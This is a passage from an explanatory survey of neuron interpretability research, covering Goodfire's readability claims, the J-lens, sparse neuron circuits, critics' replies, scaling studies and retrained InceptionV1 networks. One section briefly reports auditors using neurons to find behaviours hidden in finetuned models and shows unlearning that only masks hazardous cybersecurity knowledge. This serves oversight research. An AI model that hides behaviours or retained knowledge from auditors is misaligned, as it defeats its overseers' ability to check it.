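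Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters less than why different patterns share a neuron. He attributes the sharing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and develops related ones from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who didn't know this history would probably call the combination of "iy" and "do it yourself" arbitrary. But explanations of this kind are hard to test, because a person who looks long enough can find a link between almost any two things. A fair test would give raters real neurons and random mixtures of similar texts without telling them which was which, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT.

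### Descriptions that have to predict

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), tested descriptions in ways that leave less room for such links. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. All the researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and services and so benefits commercially if customers believe that networks are readable.

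Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, and the average probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%. This supports the decision to concentrate on strong activations, because the weak ones contribute little to ordinary predictions. The weak ones may still matter for some rare behaviours, since a loss averaged over much text hardly changes if the model fails on a few unusual prompts.

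The 92.2% also counts only the chosen experts, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons for each token. It leaves out a shared expert, which they also kept and which is active on every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai, whose replication covers 23 models, calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. Routing in the Goodfire model depends much less on the token's identity, so the same may not be true there.

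Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had one mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

Then AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which had to pass three tests:

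- In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- In the simulation test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with predictions from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- In the synthesis test, a model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

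Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject a passage about tax law without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The 95% accuracy would also be less useful in a search through ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that excite it and 95% of those that don't. Of 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that excite the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would excite the neuron.

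The simulation test is stronger than the old audit, which required only a correlation. In the simulation test, the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and those predictions have to work inside the model.

In the synthesis test, Goodfire's agents did activation maximisation on text. An agent with a good description of the neuron can write and revise a whole passage, whereas the search by Thompson and colleagues changed one token at a time. The result still shows only what the neuron responds to at its peak, so the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved also applies.

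### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute, whereas Bills and colleagues described neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had reported the median score of 0 three years earlier.

An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream. Its activation determines only the size and the sign. To translate w into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it says how fast each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in an earlier layer changes. The J-lens averages this table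 over many prompts and positions and multiplies it by U, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores:

J = average of ∂r(final) / ∂r(layer)

token scores for w = U J w

The highest-scoring tokens are those the neuron would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Researchers can list these tokens, or rebuild the direction from the vectors of a few tokens, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does.

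One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in a passage about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", the right answer, although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description based on the passages that activate it doesn't mention John.

The toy model by Bricken and colleagues helps to explain such neurons. Suppose contexts A and B are followed by the same token, while C and D each have a different next token. If A and B share the neuron, the average loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35. If A and C share it, the average loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours grouping contexts that are followed by the same token, even if they have nothing else in common.

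Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested two other objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Although they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

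The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons or poles, and it concerns only what a neuron adds, so it is not the opposite of Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that promotes "John" in a thousand unrelated contexts passes, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing all thousand contexts.

The result also depends on the J-lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens works mainly at the level of single tokens and only in a certain range of layers, so it may miss a concept that no single token names, or show it as a confusing list of words. Because the lens averages gradients, it shows the typical effect of a small change, which can differ from what the neuron does in a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that gradients from some positions corrupt this average. Their preliminary remedy is to compute a separate Jacobian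 for each cluster of activations and learn how to weight the Jacobians, which mostly means discarding those from bad clusters.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If a neuron adds a readable vector, researchers could use it as a concept vector already learned in training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on the passages that most activated them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens tokens. Neither method used labelled examples.

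The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Labelled examples therefore help more with detection than with steering. AxBench had also found that the best detectors were poor at steering.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original models. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. In another experiment, they examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. These uses require only that some neurons are readable and relevant, so they could succeed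 even if the 90% figure were much too high.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

A model could have readable neurons and still be hard to understand if every behaviour used a large share of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the next verb has to be the singular "does", to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is plural and closer.

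They gave each neuron a score for its effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, using 300 pairs of sentences, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. On 40 new pairs, they set the rest to their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else also made the model lose its preference for the right verb.

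About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts twice, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than the circuits of neurons.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it. Like the residual stream, the output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its values had to be about 100 times as large. Second, they chose neurons with integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which takes one backward pass and replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the sentence being analysed.

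Both methods belong to the same family as saliency maps but score neurons instead of words. Gradients can mislead, but this matters less here because researchers can test the result by removing the neurons. However, the sentences came from simple templates, and a small circuit need not be readable. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. This is better evidence of readability, because the neurons had the effect their description implied.

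### The critics and the choice of texts

Cammarata's essay drew sharp replies, which MIT Technology Review reported and Newsroom America relayed in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked with Huang and colleagues on their test of GPT-4's explanations, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this in October, before Goodfire published the tests of its descriptions.

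Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and the 90% can both be true because Hilton and Cammarata are measuring different things, since one can label every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He said that some people had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

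Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he objected that the claim stretches "readable" too far. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes how his team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, the goal that readable neurons would serve, to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by results. By that standard, the detection and steering tests matter more than the share of neurons with a label.

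An objection that applies to all the audits concerns the texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate surprising behaviour, so explanations need to work on texts unlike those used to find them. The post suggests five kinds:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot
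- gibberish
- strange tokens and sequences known to make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes a standard: an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they would learn from reading the prompt. An explanation would meet this standard if it showed that a neuron fires on a polite request because the model has recognised a hidden attack, but not if it only showed that a Titanic neuron fires on a passage about the Titanic. This objection is worth taking seriously because, in the BERT study, a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one collection of sentences to another. Strong results on ordinary web text provide little evidence about the prompts that matter most for safety.

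### Models, tools or question

The models changed. A model with only 512 neurons for all kinds of text has to use each one for several purposes, and Qwen3-32B has far more neurons. But in 2023 scores fell as models grew, so size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Gated neurons or better training might explain it, and the OpenAI experiments with activation functions offer some support for this. Cammarata makes a similar argument about architecture, based on retrained vision networks.

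Automatic neuron descriptions also improved. In 2023, GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, finetuned a model with 8 billion parameters for the task and described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. By automatic measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. However, these same descriptions missed "John", so better descriptions of this kind were not enough for that neuron.

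Changing the question asked about a neuron is the easiest change to demonstrate, because it can make an unreadable neuron readable. An imaginary gated neuron, when positive, makes the model more likely to output "John" in passages about password cracking and the Gospels, and responds weakly to other biblical names. When negative, it marks dates in French.

| Audit | Question | Likely verdict on this neuron |
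|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Does a short explanation predict the activation at each token? | Low score, unless the explanation covers both kinds of passage |
| Bricken and colleagues | Does one interpretation fit strong and weak activations and the effect on the output? | Low to middling |
| Cammarata | Does each pole have one main job? | Two clean poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Do the strong activations have a few roles that one can describe? | Readable, with two or three modes |
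| Shone and Dunlap | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | No, so readable |

The newer questions are reasonable, since weak activations matter little for most predictions and a neuron's effect is part of what it does. But the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different procedures, so the rise does not mean that models became 50 times as readable. Measuring how much the models themselves changed would require applying the 2026 procedure to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure to Qwen3-32B. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

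## The same measurement repeated on language models of different sizes

The most direct evidence on the effect of size comes from studies that repeat one procedure on small and large models, preferably ones that a single developer built to a common plan. Some studies count the neurons, connections or dictionary entries a person would have to go through. Others measure how easy a typical component is to interpret. A larger model can take more work to interpret even if its components are as clear as those of a smaller one.

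### Neurons needed for one token

In November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's test of how many neurons a model needs, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, the test keeps only the most active neurons in each layer. inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same rise as in Goodfire's Qwen model. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

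Google's Gemma 3 family covers the widest range of sizes. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 21.5% in the largest, with 27 billion. But the smallest model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to 286,000.

The share fell and the number rose in all four dense families. The families span different ranges of size, so the last column gives the growth in the number per doubling of the parameters.

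| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | about 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | about 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | about 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | about 18% |

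Larger models are sparser, in that a smaller share of the network matters at any moment, but they are harder to read because the number of neurons involved is larger. Someone who spent one second on each neuron would need about 4 hours to go through those behind a single token in the smallest Gemma model, and 79 hours in the largest. The number is a better guide to effort than the share because a person has to read each neuron, though neither figure measures whether the neurons make sense.

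The fixed budget is also somewhat stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise allows the small model an extra 0.087 and the large one only 0.058. This could explain part of the increase in the number of neurons, though probably not a 20-fold increase.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare because the router's sorting can make their neurons look selective. Inneratom-ai found this in two models, where the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means, an ordinary clustering method, grouped the tokens instead. Researchers also disagree about what routers sort by. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites some studies that tie routing to token identity and others that find the same experts used in several subject areas. Between two Granite mixture-of-experts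 models, the number of neurons needed rose with size, but mostly because the larger model has more layers.

### Connections needed for one task

Ordinary text calls on many abilities at once, while circuit studies pick a single task and look for the components that carry it out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model has to produce "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They studied five Pythia models, which suit a comparison of sizes because they were all trained on the same mixture of texts and the same number of tokens.

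The search treats each attention head and each MLP as one component. A connection exists wherever one component reads the output of an earlier one. The search tries removing each connection in turn and discards those whose removal hardly changes the model's output. In the table, the number of possible connections follows from the two columns to its right.

| Model | Attention heads | Possible connections | Connections in the average circuit | Share |
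|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | about 1,300 | 409 | 30.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | about 11,400 | 1,407 | 12.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | about 81,000 | 3,581 | 4.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | about 10,000 | 915 | 9.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | about 81,000 | 2,277 | 2.8% |

The share tends to fall with model size and the number tends to rise, as with the neurons, but the 1B model is an exception to both trends. It has fewer heads than the 410M model, and its circuit is about a quarter the size of the 410M model's. The number of components therefore predicts circuit size better than the number of parameters does.

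The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so their circuits can be compared with the number of components fixed. The 1.4B model is wider, and its circuit has 36% fewer connections than the 410M model's. This is only one pair of models and one task, and the count of connections leaves out that each MLP in the wider model has twice as many neurons.

Larger models also seem to contain more alternative circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with common and rare words. In the smallest model, 65.5% of the average circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words, but only 15.4% did in the largest. A circuit found with one set of words still worked about as well on the others. A circuit found in a large model is therefore one of several that work, which makes it a less complete account of how the model performs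 the task.

Circuit size also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Their circuits needed the same number of connections to reach 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model's circuit needed more to reach 90% or 95%. Comparing models of different sizes at only one threshold could therefore be misleading.

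A larger model need not have a larger circuit if researchers can retrain it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in few connections. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many possible connections as GPT-2, but the condensed circuits were of similar size. Within the Qwen3 family, the circuit for grammatical agreement shrank from 1,054 connections in the smallest model to 190 in the largest, and the one for repeating a sequence from 404 to 88. Two other tasks showed no such decline. Because the training changes the model, these figures show how compact a circuit can become but don't measure its original size.

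### Whether attention design matters more than size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than the number of parameters. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The match determines how much information, called the value, the head takes from that position. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 saves memory with grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set of keys and values.

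Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The first task was to name the recipient of a gift. For example, a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a mango to", so the answer is Mary. The second task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the third was to complete facts such as "The capital of France is".

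| Task | Removals in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Removals in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | no circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that the model itself knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |

For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text says that breaking factual recall takes eight removals, whereas its table says one.

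The contrast between the families is large, but the two columns count removals in different units. Removing one set of keys and values in Qwen disables all the heads that share it. On the first task, a single removal in Qwen therefore disables six or seven heads, more than the two to five that Pythia lost. On the second task, Qwen's removals may have disabled up to 14, 36 and 42 heads, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. Counted in heads, the advantage of grouped attention disappears on the first task and may disappear on the second, but it remains for factual recall.

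Qwen's critical heads raise another doubt because, in the two larger models, the group for names and for facts was in the first layer. Later layers may need that group's output for almost anything, so removing it could break a task without showing where the model performs that task. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, which did no harm. A more informative control would remove the critical group and test unrelated abilities.

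Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, vocabulary and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models with and without it. The prompts for the factual task also differed between the two families.

The results within each family are more reliable, because these problems affect them less. In Pythia, the number of removals rose with size on one task, fell on another and showed neither trend on the other two. In Qwen, it stayed the same except on the repeated sequences, where it rose from 2 to 6. Circuits therefore did not consistently spread out as the models grew. This is weak evidence about the largest models, because each family had only three sizes, none above 7 billion parameters.

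### Neurons for named features

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measured whether single components have a clear meaning, which connections and heads reveal little about. The study used sparse probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An ordinary probe may use every neuron in a layer to detect a feature, whereas a sparse probe may use at most k. If a probe with k = 1 detects French text as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron carries the feature. The researchers tested more than 100 features, from parts of speech to people's occupations, and lowered k step by step from 256 to 1.

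On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the features behaved differently:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from few neurons.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- Some simple features of the text, such as capital letters, needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two things happen as models grow. A larger model has room for rarer features, so some facts get their own neuron only above a certain size. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" then does worse with one neuron and needs several, even though each neuron has become more specific. Researchers who test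 with a fixed list of human concepts can mistake this splitting for a loss of clarity.

Compound words such as "social security" show why some features stay spread across several neurons. Many neurons in the early layers respond to hundreds of unrelated phrases. Only one phrase can end at any given token, so the same neuron can help represent many phrases with little risk of confusion. In Pythia 1B, the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, although none of the three was specific to it.

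Single neurons also mattered less in larger models. Switching off one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold. Tests that remove one neuron at a time will therefore show smaller effects in larger models, even where the neuron's meaning is clear.

### Neurons that separately trained models share

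Sparse probes can find only features on a researcher's list. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a list by looking for neurons that appear in more than one model. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if they are each other's closest match.

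Across language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore increases the number of matches by 41% to 62%, but reduces the share of neurons with a match by 19% to 29%. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number showed no trend with size.

The larger models in these comparisons had often been trained on more text. Dravid and colleagues therefore compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point, at five sizes and after equal amounts of training. From 14 million to 410 million parameters, the number of neurons grew 32-fold but matches grew only tenfold, from 517 to 5,178, so the matched share fell from 16.8% to 5.3%. Few studies of language models isolate size this well, though the largest model here is tiny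 by current standards.

The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues compared the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream with the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary. As model size increased, the vectors of matched neurons pointed more clearly to a few tokens, while those of the other neurons showed almost no selectivity at any size. One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from a collection of program code. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09.

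To explain this split, they assume that features differ in how useful they are, with the r-th most useful worth r^−β, and that a model has a limited budget for keeping features apart. The budget grows in proportion to the number of neurons N, and each further improvement to one feature is worth less than the last. The best allocation keeps feature r separate to the degree

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff r₀ and leaves the rest mixed. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β). With β = 1.5, a model with eight times as many neurons separates four times as many features, and the most useful ones stand out about eight times as strongly. But the separated features now occupy half the previous share of neurons. The model assumes that there are always more features than neurons. If a network ran out of features worth storing, the mixed share could shrink, as in the toy model by Guo and colleagues.

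This split may reconcile results that seem to conflict. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons at each size and found that they responded less specifically in larger models. A random neuron in a large model is usually unmatched, so average specificity can fall even as the clearest neurons become clearer. The lower scores that Bills and colleagues found in larger models are also consistent with this split. But a match doesn't prove that people can understand a neuron, and Dravid and colleagues describe their selectivity measures as proxies.

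*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that standard scores count a neuron as having mixed meanings when it responds to one word in two senses, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. On texts with such words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form instead of expressing different concepts. The underlying pattern appeared in all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, so neurons at every size may look more mixed than they are.

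### A 70-billion-parameter model examined by hand

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods from small models still work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters score 25% and 26% when they have to name the letter, which is no better than guessing, while the largest scores 68%. They therefore could not compare one circuit across sizes, but their results show which steps of the analysis became difficult.

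The researchers succeeded in finding the relevant components. They multiplied each component's output by the final matrix to see how much it directly raised the correct letter's score. Of the 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. The researchers then copied these 45 components' activations from the model's run on one question into its run on another question with a different correct answer. This shifted most of the model's preference to the first question's answer.

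Explaining what the components do was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Their queries and keys have 128 dimensions each, but three were enough to keep the heads working. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these three encode a position in a list, such as "the second item". This explanation still held when the punctuation changed. But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they must also encode something about the usual letters. The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller total effect.

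They also left the inside of the MLPs and much of the earlier circuit unexplored, and they describe the work as labour-intensive. The tools for locating components therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, but the interpretation remained partial. It is uncertain whether size caused the difficulty, because nobody could examine the same behaviour in a smaller Chinchilla.

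### What a dictionary costs

Sparse autoencoders replace some of this manual work with computation, but the cost grows with the model. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that larger language models need more dictionary entries to reach the same reconstruction error with equally many entries active. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives their formula for the error with n entries, of which k are active at a time:

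L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. If α were 0.3, halving this term would take ten times as many entries. The second term is a floor that no dictionary can get below unless more entries may be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to a single layer of a model from the GPT-4 series.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of work that Anthropic first published in 2024 on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, examines how to allocate a given amount of compute. For activation vectors of fixed length, the compute required is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. As compute increased, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The error fell approximately as a power of the compute, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute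 than the last.

Suppose one transformer is twice as wide as another and has twice as many layers, which gives it about eight times as many parameters. Its activation vectors are twice as long. If each dictionary also needs twice as many entries and twice as much training data, training one dictionary takes roughly eight times as much compute, and training one for every layer takes roughly 16 times as much. In this example, the compute for dictionaries grows faster than the number of parameters but more slowly than the compute for training the model, which rises roughly 64-fold if the training text also grows eightfold.

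*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) counts distinct activation vectors separately from how often training uses them. Beyond a point that depends on the dictionary and the training budget, more distinct vectors add little, so researchers can store fewer and reuse them.

In practice, researchers often keep the dictionary the same size for larger models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used dictionaries with 16,384 entries per layer for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. At all three sizes, it found much the same pattern in how well automatic labels carry over to other languages, scripts and wordings. This suggests that the labels do not become less dependable as the model grows. But if Gao and colleagues are right, a dictionary of fixed size captures less of a larger model, and studying its labels cannot show what it misses.

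Larger models may also be better at describing their own activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains a small adapter that lets a model describe its own activation vectors in words. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, these descriptions improved faster than the models' ability to describe the same topics directly, which levelled off at an intermediate size. The vectors stood for topics people had chosen in advance, so the result is little evidence about features that nobody has thought to look for.

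## Networks retrained with one thing changed

Developers rarely change only one thing between models, so comparing finished models doesn't show which change caused a difference. Comparing more models helps little, because size and training quality have increased together over the past decade.

Retraining can separate these causes. Researchers train two networks from scratch, with one thing changed in the second, and apply the same test to both. Training starts from random weights, so two runs never produce identical neurons, and a small difference may be due to chance. A large difference probably comes from the change. The CoinRun study varied the training data. Later experiments have varied the architecture, the size, and constraints meant to make a network easier to interpret.

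### InceptionV1 with a newer design

The last layer of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) was the hardest part of the network to read. Cammarata and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons there when they first studied it. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of Cammarata's essay, gives the estimate from that time as 5%. Cammarata has since retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable, and he finds the whole network broadly readable.

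DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt and mentions its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections let information that later layers need bypass a layer. InceptionV1 lacks them, so the neurons in every module have to carry that information. This may be part of what Cammarata means when he writes that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow".

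The experiment rules out size and data as causes of the improvement. It doesn't show which architectural change was responsible, because ConvNeXt also has larger filters and a different activation function, among other things.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range in size, compared with a 13-fold range in the nine-model study with human participants. All were broadly legible. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for specific cars. Neither the valley of confused abstractions nor superposition predicts this, because either would give the small networks neurons that are hard to name.

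The strength of this evidence depends on how one distinguishes a coarse concept from a mixture. A neuron that responds to cars, vans and tractors detects vehicles. If it also responds to lawnmowers and ovens, one person might call it a machine detector and another a jumble. "Broadly legible" is also a loose standard for comparing networks of different sizes, because a network could become somewhat less clear and still meet it.

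The result is hard to reconcile with the studies by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which GoogLeNet did at least as well as newer networks. The discrepancy may be partly because they averaged over many layers, while the 99% figure covers only the last one. Participants can also succeed at their task by relying on visual resemblance. They can match a new photograph of a car to reference pictures of cars and cats without knowing why the network groups the two. People could therefore do well at matching images for GoogLeNet's late neurons even if those neurons are hard to describe.

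### A layer cut from 480 neurons to 10

Cammarata also reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. According to Leiphone, the ten neurons were all interpretable but responded to broader features than the original neurons. One neuron for curves and loops replaced about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a more elaborate set.

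Leiphone argues that this result refutes superposition, on the grounds that the theory predicts a network this short of space will mix unrelated features. But superposition helps a network only when features are rarely active. Curves occur in almost every photograph, so even a supporter of superposition might expect merging in a layer of curve detectors. The same experiment on a late layer, where a neuron may respond to one breed of dog, would be a harder test.

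*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), by contrast, offers evidence for superposition. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covers. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The extra curve detectors are weak evidence, since a curve at 30 degrees will partly excite the neurons for 20 and 40 degrees, and an autoencoder can turn that combination into a separate feature. The split neurons are harder to explain without superposition. Leiphone reports Cammarata's reply that autoencoder features respond to a range several times as wide as the original neurons do, and so are not the cleaner units they are supposed to be.

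### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Synthetic pictures generated to activate it showed cats, foxes and cars. According to the standard reading, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody can find a feature they share.

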